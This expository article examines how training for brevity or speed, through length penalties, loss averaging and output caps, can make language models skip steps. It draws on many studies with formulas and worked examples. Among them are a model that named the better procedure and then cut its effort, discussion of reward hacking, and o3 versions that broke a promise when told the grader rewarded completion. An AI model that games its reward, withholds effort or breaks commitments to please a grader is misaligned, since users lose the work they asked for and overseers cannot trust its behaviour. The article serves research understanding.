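# Side objectives from fine-tuning: how training for brevity or speed can pull a model away from its task

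## What a side objective is

A side objective is a preference that a language model acquired in training and that is not part of its current task. Brevity and speed are the usual examples. Developers often train models to keep answers short or to finish quickly, and these preferences can persist in tasks that need longer answers or more time. The model then takes too few measurements, skips steps or leaves out its reasons.

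Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, describe a case that looks like the effect of a side objective. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to arrange five blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The model had to measure the blocks, each measurement had random error, and the instructions mentioned that repeated measurements improve the estimate. The model measured every block once. It then wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements of each, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built towers that fell short of the best arrangement. A trained preference for finishing early is one of several possible explanations for why it stopped measuring even though it had just named the better procedure.

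### How training shapes preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the text in a very large collection. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) takes as its standard case a model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a learned predictor of human ratings, gives each rollout a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

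In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), two small models learn to answer short factual questions under a simple reward rule. An answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader rejects it. "I don't know" earns 0.5, a value that users of the finished model never see. Answering therefore earns more on average than "I don't know" only where the model is right more than half the time. If "I don't know" had earned 0.2, answering would have earned more wherever the model was right more than a fifth of the time, and the same procedure would have pushed the models towards guessing.

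Models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. They produce tokens one at a time, and many write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token takes computation, so a longer output costs more and keeps the user waiting. Long answers also take longer to read and can make the main point harder to find. So developers have commercial reasons to favour short, quick outputs. One way to encourage them in training is a length penalty, a part of the reward that falls as the output gets longer.

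Everitt and colleagues connect this practice with incomplete effort. They note that developers may have fine-tuned models to limit the length of their outputs and complete tasks promptly, which could conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. They compare this with humans and animals, who always trade off an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. The trade-off is similar, but an animal benefits from the energy it saves, whereas the tokens a model saves benefit whoever pays for them. The link to fine-tuning is also a conjecture. The experiments measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

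### What falls outside the term

A side objective is different from an inability to do the task, and telling them apart requires some idea of what the model could have done. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they estimate those capabilities by testing parts of the task separately. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little prompting or fine-tuning quickly gets it to perform well there.

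A model's inability to do a task can easily look like a lack of effort. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes towards a goal square. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a model's internal activations, to recover where the model placed itself, the walls and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map. Those moves look careless from outside, but the model's inaccurate map of the maze accounts for them.

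Following a request for brevity is also different from having a side objective. When a user asks for one sentence, brevity becomes part of the task goal, and a one-sentence reply serves it. The task goal is whatever the user or designer wants done in the case at hand. A side objective appears when the model is brief though nobody asked it to be, or when it cuts more than the request called for.

Ngo and colleagues define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward and what its designer wants. In one example they cite, human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. A length penalty doesn't have to involve this kind of exploit, since the developer may want shorter outputs and get them. But if the penalty is so heavy that skipping a necessary check raises the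 total reward, a model that skips the check is exploiting a badly set reward. The terms still differ, because "reward hacking" describes how a behaviour earns its reward, while "side objective" describes a preference that the model keeps after training, including on tasks that no grader scores.

The most closely related concept is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it only for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

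One example from Shah and colleagues concerns speed. Their agent earned reward for chopping trees, with no bonus for chopping quickly. The trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. Early in training, the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its reward, so its experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. Once it became competent, it cleared the trees in most copies of the environment, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back.

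Goal misgeneralisation in this sense requires that the feedback during training was correct. A preference for brevity that developed from rewards for accuracy alone could qualify. The case is less clear if the preference came from a length penalty, because the developer did reward shortness. If the developer meant the penalty to trim padding but set it too high, and the model was then terse on tasks unlike any in training, there would be both incorrect feedback and goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly allows for the two occurring together. The term "side objective" covers all these cases, since it depends on what the model ends up preferring and on what the task requires.

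### Three meanings of "objective"

An objective may be a term in the reward, such as a deduction for each token past a limit. The term is written in the training code, where anyone with access can read it, and it is not used after training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "base objective" for the whole criterion by which training selects a model.

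An objective can also mean a stable tendency in behaviour. A model that ends its work early across many tasks and prompt wordings behaves as though brevity were one of its aims. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to optimise its behavioural objective, and they warn against inferring much from it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Shah and colleagues also define a goal by behaviour, without requiring an internal representation or desire. Arghal and colleagues recorded a small tendency of this kind when they put a useless key into their mazes. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in a game, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

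In the strictest sense, a side objective is a goal represented inside the model. Ngo and colleagues attribute such a goal to a system that consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that runs its own internal search, and they call the criterion of that search the mesa-objective. A model with brevity as an internal goal would predict how long each plan takes and choose a shorter one because it is shorter.

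A habit and an internal goal can look the same during training but lead to different behaviour in new situations. A model with a habit of taking one reading will keep taking one reading, while a model whose goal is to finish early could also find shortcuts that never came up in training, such as inventing a result to avoid a slow computation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post on AI motivation, makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

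### Whether a reward becomes a goal

Researchers disagree about how a term in the reward relates to goals inside the model. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not naturally produce systems that pursue reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at the time, so training strengthens those computations. Training could strengthen a thought about reward only if that thought were already present. Turner also argues that selecting for reward need not produce something that seeks reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly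 care about other things.

On this view, a length penalty strengthens whatever made outputs end early, such as dropping a second check or accepting the first plausible result. A model could acquire many such habits without representing length. Brevity could still become a learned goal, because Turner expects agents to come to value things that accompanied reward, such as rubbish being in the bin. Turner denies that the reward signal itself becomes the main aim.

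Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect internal goals of some kind. Their argument starts from a fixed amount of optimisation, P, that training can spend across N situations, each needing its own policy. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a model that can itself perform x bits of search when it runs costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then receives

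(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. As N grows, the first part shrinks while x keeps its full value, so varied training tasks favour models that search for good actions on the spot. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser and the calculation a toy model.

A model that searches, called a mesa-optimiser, needs a criterion to search by, and training checks that criterion only through the model's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score equally well until a blue door appears. Similarly, if short answers sufficed throughout training, "be right without waste" and "be short" would score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on the time a model takes "a double-edged sword". The penalty makes mesa-optimisers less likely to arise, because search takes time, but it favours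 those with a crude substitute goal when they do arise, because working out what the full objective requires also takes time.

Neither argument involves the reward being copied into the model. The main question is how much of a model's behaviour comes from search towards a goal and how much from habits tied to particular contexts. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about systems more advanced than those of 2019 and offered theoretical considerations rather than concrete examples. Turner reasoned mainly about agents that begin training with no concept of reward, and has since conceded that pretrained language models already have the concept, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, accept that a reward-seeker and a model with a collection of narrow drives could score equally well in training. They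 add that pressure for speed might favour the narrow drives, since a context-specific rule runs faster than reasoning about reward. If so, the pressure that makes a model brief also makes its brevity more likely to be a set of habits.

Newer experiments are evidence against the view that side objectives are only habits, at least for some models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then gave the copies a task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9%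 when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Fixed habits would not readily make behavior depend on beliefs about the grader in this way. The method does not show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The tests covered honesty and coding style, not length, but a model of this kind would presumably be terse where it expected a grader to reward terseness, and could be expansive elsewhere.

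Looking inside the model has not settled the question either. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover the approximate position of the goal square and, after the model had reasoned, its next move about 66% of the time. They then altered activations to test whether this information affected the model's actions. Changing a single layer had no effect, and the actions shifted only when all layers were changed at once. They leave the causal link open, even though the prompt stated the goal. An unstated preference for short outputs would be harder to find. Most of the evidence on brevity and speed therefore concerns behaviour, and a finding that a model "prefers" short answers usually shows only that it tends to give them.

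Even a well-established tendency is a fault only when it conflicts with the task. One reading per block is enough for someone who wants a rough guess within seconds, but not for someone who asked for the most even towers the blocks allow. An evaluator can call brevity a divergence only after stating which task the model was given.

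## What a length penalty rewards

The most direct source of a preference for brevity is a reward that pays for it. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes the common form as the reward for the task minus a fixed price for every token:

reward = task reward − β × number of tokens

The per-token penalty β is the same whether a token is part of a necessary step or a redundant restatement of the question. Researchers have refined this formula in many ways, mostly by changing which outputs it penalizes and what counts as long.

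A length penalty's effect on the model depends on how attempts compare with each other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, often 16. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training can therefore make a correct answer less likely because other correct answers in its group were shorter.

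### Four ways to write the penalty

The bluntest design is a cut-off. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything a model writes after a limit of L tokens and score what remains:

reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise

Responses that already fit within the limit come under no further pressure to shorten, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Beyond the limit, a correct solution earns no more than a wrong one. Hou and colleagues tried limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, stated the limit in the prompt, and in some runs lowered it in stages so that the model could adapt. When choosing which saved version of the model to keep, they took the one with the shortest outputs among those that had lost no more than 10% of the model's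 original accuracy, in relative terms, on a set of validation problems. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a harsher cut-off, giving 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an output that exceeds the maximum length.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt. Each training problem ends with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they draw at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is

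reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

They set α to 0.0003. At that price a correct answer is worth about 3,300 tokens of deviation. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens and the model needs 3,900 to get the answer right, it earns 1 − 1.14 = −0.14, whereas a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens earns 0. Answers that are too short lose reward as well. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model that generates search queries, objects that a model can then fill its budget with repetition. A second version of L1, called L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

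reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. In both versions the user names the length, so keeping to it is part of the task goal, though coming in far below a ceiling is not.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compares attempts with each other. The reward in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) is 1 or 0 for correctness plus a weight β times a length term. For each attempt, the length term starts from

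λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group)

which runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A correct attempt receives λ. A wrong attempt receives λ only where λ is negative, and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Unlike a cut-off, this reward has no resting point. However short the attempts become, one of them is still the longest, and the gap between longest and shortest is worth the same whether it is 10 tokens or 10,000.

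Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty to correct answers only, as a discount:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the standardised length of the attempt, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean length of correct answers to the same problem. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a number between 0 and 1. It gives about 0.27 at z = −1, 0.5 at the mean and 0.73 at z = +1. Since α is below 1, even an extremely long correct answer keeps some reward, while a wrong answer gets 0. Arora and Zanette conclude that a correct response always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one.

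### How the worse strategy can win

That guarantee applies to finished answers, but a model starting on a problem can only choose an approach. Each approach leads to a correct answer some of the time, and training reinforces it according to the average reward it earns.

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. A careful strategy checks its result, is right 94% of the time and produces answers one standard deviation longer than the mean (z = +1). A hasty strategy skips the check, is right 84% of the time and comes out one standard deviation shorter (z = −1). At α = 0.4, the strongest setting that Arora and Zanette tried, the expected rewards are

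careful: 0.94 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.73) ≈ 0.67

hasty: 0.84 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.27) ≈ 0.75

A reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one and still favour the strategy that makes more errors. Here the hasty strategy earns more, although it makes 16 errors in 100 problems and the careful one makes 6. Each of the hasty strategy's 84 correct answers scores about 0.18 more than a long one would, for a total gain of 15.5. It gets ten fewer answers right, but a long correct answer scores only 0.71 under this penalty, so it loses 7.1.

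The two strategies tie at α ≈ 0.22. At the weaker settings that Arora and Zanette tried, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the careful strategy would stay ahead, though only just at 0.2. Training changes the mix of strategies, and with it the mean length, but if the model uses only these two, the tie stays between about 0.18 and 0.22 whatever their shares. At α = 0.4, the hasty strategy would stay ahead as long as its accuracy was above about 75%. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests the same penalty at strengths up to α = 1.0, where a strategy that is right 35% of the time would beat the careful one.

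The Kimi formula allows the same reversal. Suppose the careful attempt is the longest in its group and the hasty one the shortest. The careful strategy then loses 0.5β whether it is right or wrong, so it earns 0.94 − 0.5β on average. The hasty strategy gains 0.5β when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, so it earns 0.84 × (1 + 0.5β). Haste wins once β exceeds about 0.11. Similar sums for the other designs give these conditions:

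| Design | The hasty strategy earns more when |
|---|---|
| Discount on correct answers | α exceeds about 0.22 |
| Comparison within the group | β exceeds about 0.11 |
| Cut-off, 0 for an overrun | careful attempts overrun the limit more than about 11% of the time |
| Cut-off, −1 for an overrun | careful attempts overrun the limit more than about 5% of the time |
| Exact target length, α = 0.0003 | hasty answers land more than about 330 tokens nearer the target on average |

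A developer might knowingly accept such a trade, since much shorter answers can be worth losing ten points of accuracy on some tasks. But α and β don't show how much accuracy will be lost for a given reduction in length. That depends on how much a check improves accuracy on each problem, which the developer usually doesn't know when setting the penalty.

Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy in what they call a highly simplified setup. They assume that the model can learn any set of response probabilities for each prompt separately, and that it can produce at least one correct response to every prompt. The best model under the penalty then always gives a short, correct response. No strategy in this setup is right 84% of the time, because the model has in effect learned which responses are right for each prompt. An actual network uses the same parameters for all its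 problems, so if it learns to skip checks, it will skip them on new problems too, including those where a check would have caught a mistake.

### One price for easy and hard problems

A fixed length penalty also works badly across problems of different difficulty, because hard ones need more tokens. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If γ is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer to a hard problem that needs 8,000 tokens earns 0.2, which leaves little incentive to find it. An easy problem solved in 500 tokens earns 0.95, and another 500 tokens of padding would lower the reward by only 0.05. The fixed penalty therefore suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and does too little to discourage waste on easy ones, which Peng and colleagues call the difficulty-penalty mismatch.

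They also show that wrong attempts distort the comparison between right ones. Let ρ be the share of attempts in the group that are correct, and M the mean length of the correct ones. Subtracting the group's average reward from that of a correct attempt leaves

(1 − ρ) − γ × (length − ρ × M)

The formula compares the attempt's length with ρ × M, though M would be the sensible comparison. If one attempt in four succeeds and the successful ones average 4,000 tokens, ρ × M is 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long. At γ = 0.0001, that answer has a value of 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly. Only a correct answer of more than 8,500 tokens would have a negative value.

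One half of the mismatch diagnosis, that a fixed penalty is lenient on easy problems, fits the experiments poorly. Peng and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with GRPO and a plain linear length penalty. Its answers became 75% shorter on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only 16% shorter on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult competition. Accuracy also fell most on GSM8K.

A calculation by Arora and Zanette suggests why. On a problem that the model always solves, attempts differ in reward only through their length. If those rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the shortest attempt gets an advantage of

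(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

and α has cancelled out. A developer who lowers α to be gentle gets the same pressure on these problems as before. Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason, after finding that with it both length and accuracy dropped quickly.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a related weakness of cut-offs in *DLER*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA. When they imposed a limit, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the training problems at first earned no reward, mostly because every attempt ran over. The model learns nothing from such a group, so problems it could already solve with short answers dominated its training. Later, all the attempts were correct on around 40% of the problems. In one run the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000 and nothing in the reward formula favours 2,000 tokens over 4,000. Liu and colleagues attribute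 this to overfitting on easy problems.

### Repairs

One remedy is to judge length relative to the problem, as the standardised z does. *ERR+* (2026) uses the mean length of the attempts in a group to estimate difficulty, so a long answer to a hard problem is penalised only if it is long compared with the other attempts. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) argues that standardising discards the actual length and makes the trade-off between efficiency and correctness hard to control. Its length term is 1 + α / length^p, which falls steeply for short answers and is almost flat for long ones. With p = 1, growing from 500 to 1,000 tokens lowers this term 136 times as much as growing from 8,000 to 8,500. Standardising does even out the pressure between problems, but it does nothing to reduce haste within a problem, and the penalty in the worked example was standardised.

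Many designs weaken the penalty where the model often fails. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises only answers near the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty on correct ones by a power of the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The penalty in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* grows with the number of correct attempts in a group of attempts at the same question. GRPO-λ, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), applies a length penalty only to groups with the highest share of correct answers, because accuracy can otherwise collapse early in training. Liu and colleagues tighten their cut-off for questions the model already answers reliably and relax it for harder ones. *Think Right* (2025) sets its length reward separately for each level of difficulty and guarantees a minimum bonus to longer correct answers.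 Its first experiment lacked these features and simply favoured shorter attempts, which sharply reduced both length and accuracy.

Peng and colleagues go further and separate the two advantages. One advantage compares attempts on correctness alone. The other compares the lengths of correct attempts with each other, so wrong attempts no longer pull the yardstick down, and the solve rate scales it. The result for a correct attempt is

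total advantage = accuracy advantage − β × solve rate × length advantage

With this rule the token savings were about 60% on GSM8K and a little over 20% on AIME 2025.

However, a high solve rate can mean either that a problem is easy or that a careless method usually succeeds on it, and these repairs treat both cases alike. In the worked example, an even mix of careful and hasty attempts succeeds 89% of the time, so the problem looks easy. Multiplying α by the solve rate lowers it only from 0.4 to about 0.36, still well above 0.22, where careful and hasty attempts tie. Under the separated advantages, training would favor hasty attempts once β passed about 0.27.

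A length penalty that weakens when accuracy falls responds to the right quantity. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Su and Cardie adjust the penalty's coefficient during training based on the model's current accuracy. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues treat length control as a constrained optimisation problem with an adaptive penalty, arguing that fixed penalties are hard to tune and can't adapt as the model's abilities change. In the worked example, a drift towards haste would lower accuracy from 94% and so weaken the penalty. But overall accuracy can hide a loss on a subset of problems. If haste lowers accuracy by ten points on a tenth of the problems, overall accuracy falls by only one point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

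Other researchers want to stop penalizing token count, or to penalize fewer tokens. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* objects that an output may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed a popular answer without using the input. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls token count a lossy signal and tries to detect why a response is long by looking for places where the model's answer drifts. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* still penalizes length, but only when an attempt is correct and longer than an efficient attempt from the same group. Even then, it penalizes only tokens in the excess part where the model was highly uncertain what to write next.

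Liu and colleagues doubt that the design of the penalty matters much. They used a plain cut-off and changed the algorithm, normalising rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group, discarding problems on which all attempts failed or all succeeded, and allowing larger updates in favour of rare tokens. With these changes, the cut-off matched or beat more elaborate penalties. Peng and colleagues blame how the reward combines correctness and length, and say that tuning can't fix the problem. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Under a cut-off, the most accurate strategy that fits within the limit also earns the most reward, so any further loss of accuracy comes from the algorithm. When every token is penalised, a hasty strategy can earn the most, and a better algorithm would only find it more reliably.

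### What developers say they use

Several companies describe length penalties in their technical reports. Moonshot introduced the group comparison in *Kimi k1.5* because the model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which made training and use more expensive, and because people often dislike overlong reasoning. The penalty slowed early training, so Moonshot turned it on only after an initial period. In a separate later phase, Moonshot applied the penalty again and greatly reduced the maximum response length to produce a model with short reasoning.

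For its next model, Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task. During training, it cut off and penalized responses that exceeded the budget, because outside reasoning tasks the benefit of longer responses often doesn't justify their cost (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). The budgets account for difficulty only by task type, so an unusually hard request still gets a small budget if its type has one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a different kind of limit, on the number of steps that a team of agents must take one after another, which creates pressure to reduce elapsed time.

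The South Korean company NAVER adopted both L1 rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact target, followed by about 100 with the ceiling "to greedily reduce the reasoning length when possible". The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, much larger than in the original experiments. *Apriel-Reasoner*, from the software company ServiceNow, uses the penalty scaled by solve rate.

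JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained a model with a thinking mode and an ordinary mode, and wanted to keep visible second thoughts out of the ordinary answers (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). It added a penalty that rises in three tiers with the number of words that signal reflection, exempting maths and reasoning in thinking mode. Near the end of training, answers to maths problems in the ordinary mode contained 0.6 such words on average, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters was also lower, but by a smaller proportion, at 0.21 against 0.75. Dividing the words per answer by this rate suggests that the answers were roughly two thirds shorter, so penalising a short list of words seems to have penalised length too. It is unclear from these counts whether the model stopped checking its work or only stopped saying that it was checking.

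The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* gives the frankest account of what can happen. A fixed penalty first led the model to answer directly, with almost no visible reasoning. Without a separate check on quality, that behavior did not last. Under continued pressure, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could keep its queries tied to the input. The company concludes that making a response shorter than the request requires has no value in itself.

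These reports show that developers use quite different methods to reward brevity in models they release. None of them covers Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model in the block-stacking test.

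## Length preferences that nobody put in the reward

A model can also learn a length preference from a reward that has no length term. The preference may come from the formula that turns rewards into updates, the cap on output length, a reward that ignores the explanation, or a learned grader that scores long answers higher. Some of these shorten outputs and others lengthen them.

### Averaging in the loss

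GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. To update the model, it averages over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts. Averaging over tokens means dividing by the attempt's length:

weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the attempt

When training divides an answer's advantage by its length, it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token with a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Between correct answers of those lengths with equal advantages, training encourages each token of the shorter one ten times as strongly. The standard policy-gradient formula doesn't divide by length. Adding this division has roughly the same effect as scoring each whole answer at its advantage divided by its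 length, which reduces both the penalty for a long wrong answer and the reward for a long correct one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. They argued that the division by length could explain part of the growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain it. They speculated that the practice came from pretraining, where all blocks of text have the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

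Their fix, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. They tested it by training a small Qwen model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Outputs grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts, so the comparison shows the combined effect of both changes.

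*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of the averaging. It compares GRPO's average with one taken over all the tokens in a group, which gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight. On a small Qwen3 base model, GRPO's average made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. On a DeepSeek model of similar size, training was stable. Dividing by length changes little when all attempts are about equally long, and the DeepSeek model's attempts at the same problem varied far less in length than the Qwen model's, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean compared with 110%.

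*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also describes unhealthy growth in length under GRPO, which averages the loss over each output's tokens. Very long outputs often contained gibberish and repetition, which the penalty did little to discourage because it was divided by the output's length. But this division can't be the only reason wrong answers grow. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax used a loss that weights tokens equally, and its model's wrong answers still lengthened much faster than its correct ones.

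The same division can also make a model terse. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to favour shorter responses when it trains only on correct answers, and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers. Ordinary training uses both, so the two effects partly cancel. GSPO, a successor to GRPO, can upset this balance. Both algorithms leave out updates that would change the model too much, but GRPO does this for single tokens and GSPO for whole answers. With commonly used settings, GSPO leaves out more wrong answers than correct ones. The correct answers then have more influence on training, and the division favours the short ones among them.

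In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images. They changed only the loss function, and the length of the model's outputs grew under GRPO but collapsed under GSPO. The reward included a length penalty, but it was the same in both runs and applied only above 3,584 tokens. When they multiplied each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length, the collapse disappeared. On two text models, the corrected loss produced outputs about one and a half times as long as GSPO did. For the smaller model, average accuracy on four sets of maths problems rose from 37.3% to 41.3%.

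This is good evidence that a loss function can make a model's answers shorter without any reward for brevity, and that this can reduce accuracy. But when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained on additional maths problems that needed more complex reasoning, outputs grew longer even under GSPO. The formula's bias toward short answers seems to prevail only where short answers often suffice to earn the reward.

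### Hitting the length limit

Training runs need a maximum output length, because long outputs take up memory and time. If a model reaches the limit before giving a final answer, the grader normally scores the attempt as wrong. Even if the developer chose the limit only to fit the hardware, it favours quick approaches just as the deliberate cut-offs in ThinkPrune do.

By default, the training system in *DAPO* gave truncated outputs a punitive reward. Its developers suspected that this confused the model about whether its reasoning was valid. They first tried overlong filtering, which leaves truncated outputs out of the update altogether. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. After another change had brought it to 38%, they added a graded penalty. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then follows

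length reward = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

until it reaches −1 at the new maximum of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer otherwise earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Accuracy rose to 41%. The graded penalty replaces an accidental pressure towards brevity with an explicit one, but it gives the model some warning before the limit.

These results show that the treatment of truncated outputs affects accuracy. They don't show how much the default taught the model to be brief, because the comparison tracks accuracy and the randomness of the model's choices but not output length. The NVIDIA run whose output length settled well below the cut-off is a more direct indication of that effect.

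Removing long attempts from training can make a model's outputs longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes an attempt to shorten outputs by sampling 16 responses to each problem and training only on the eight shortest. Two models trained this way produced longer outputs than they did without the filter. The suggested explanation is that the models could no longer learn from long wrong answers. If so, overlong filtering also removes a pressure toward shorter outputs.

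*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small conversational model whose reasoning and final answers both became considerably wordier during reinforcement learning. The developers increased the length penalties in the part of training that used a model as grader. Everywhere else, they deliberately used the length limit to curb wordiness by switching off overlong filtering, so that truncated outputs counted again. Together these steps controlled the wordiness, but without separate runs it is unclear how much the limit contributed. Alternating between stricter and looser settings then helped improve accuracy while keeping outputs shorter.

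### Paying only for the label

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to judge whether content broke a policy. The prompt contained the content, account details, the policy, and instructions to think step by step, give a verdict on each step, and then make a final true-or-false decision. The training used GRPO without the usual term that keeps a model close to its starting point. When the models were simply rewarded for matching the correct final label, their reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, responses had very brief or empty explanations followed by only "True" or "False".

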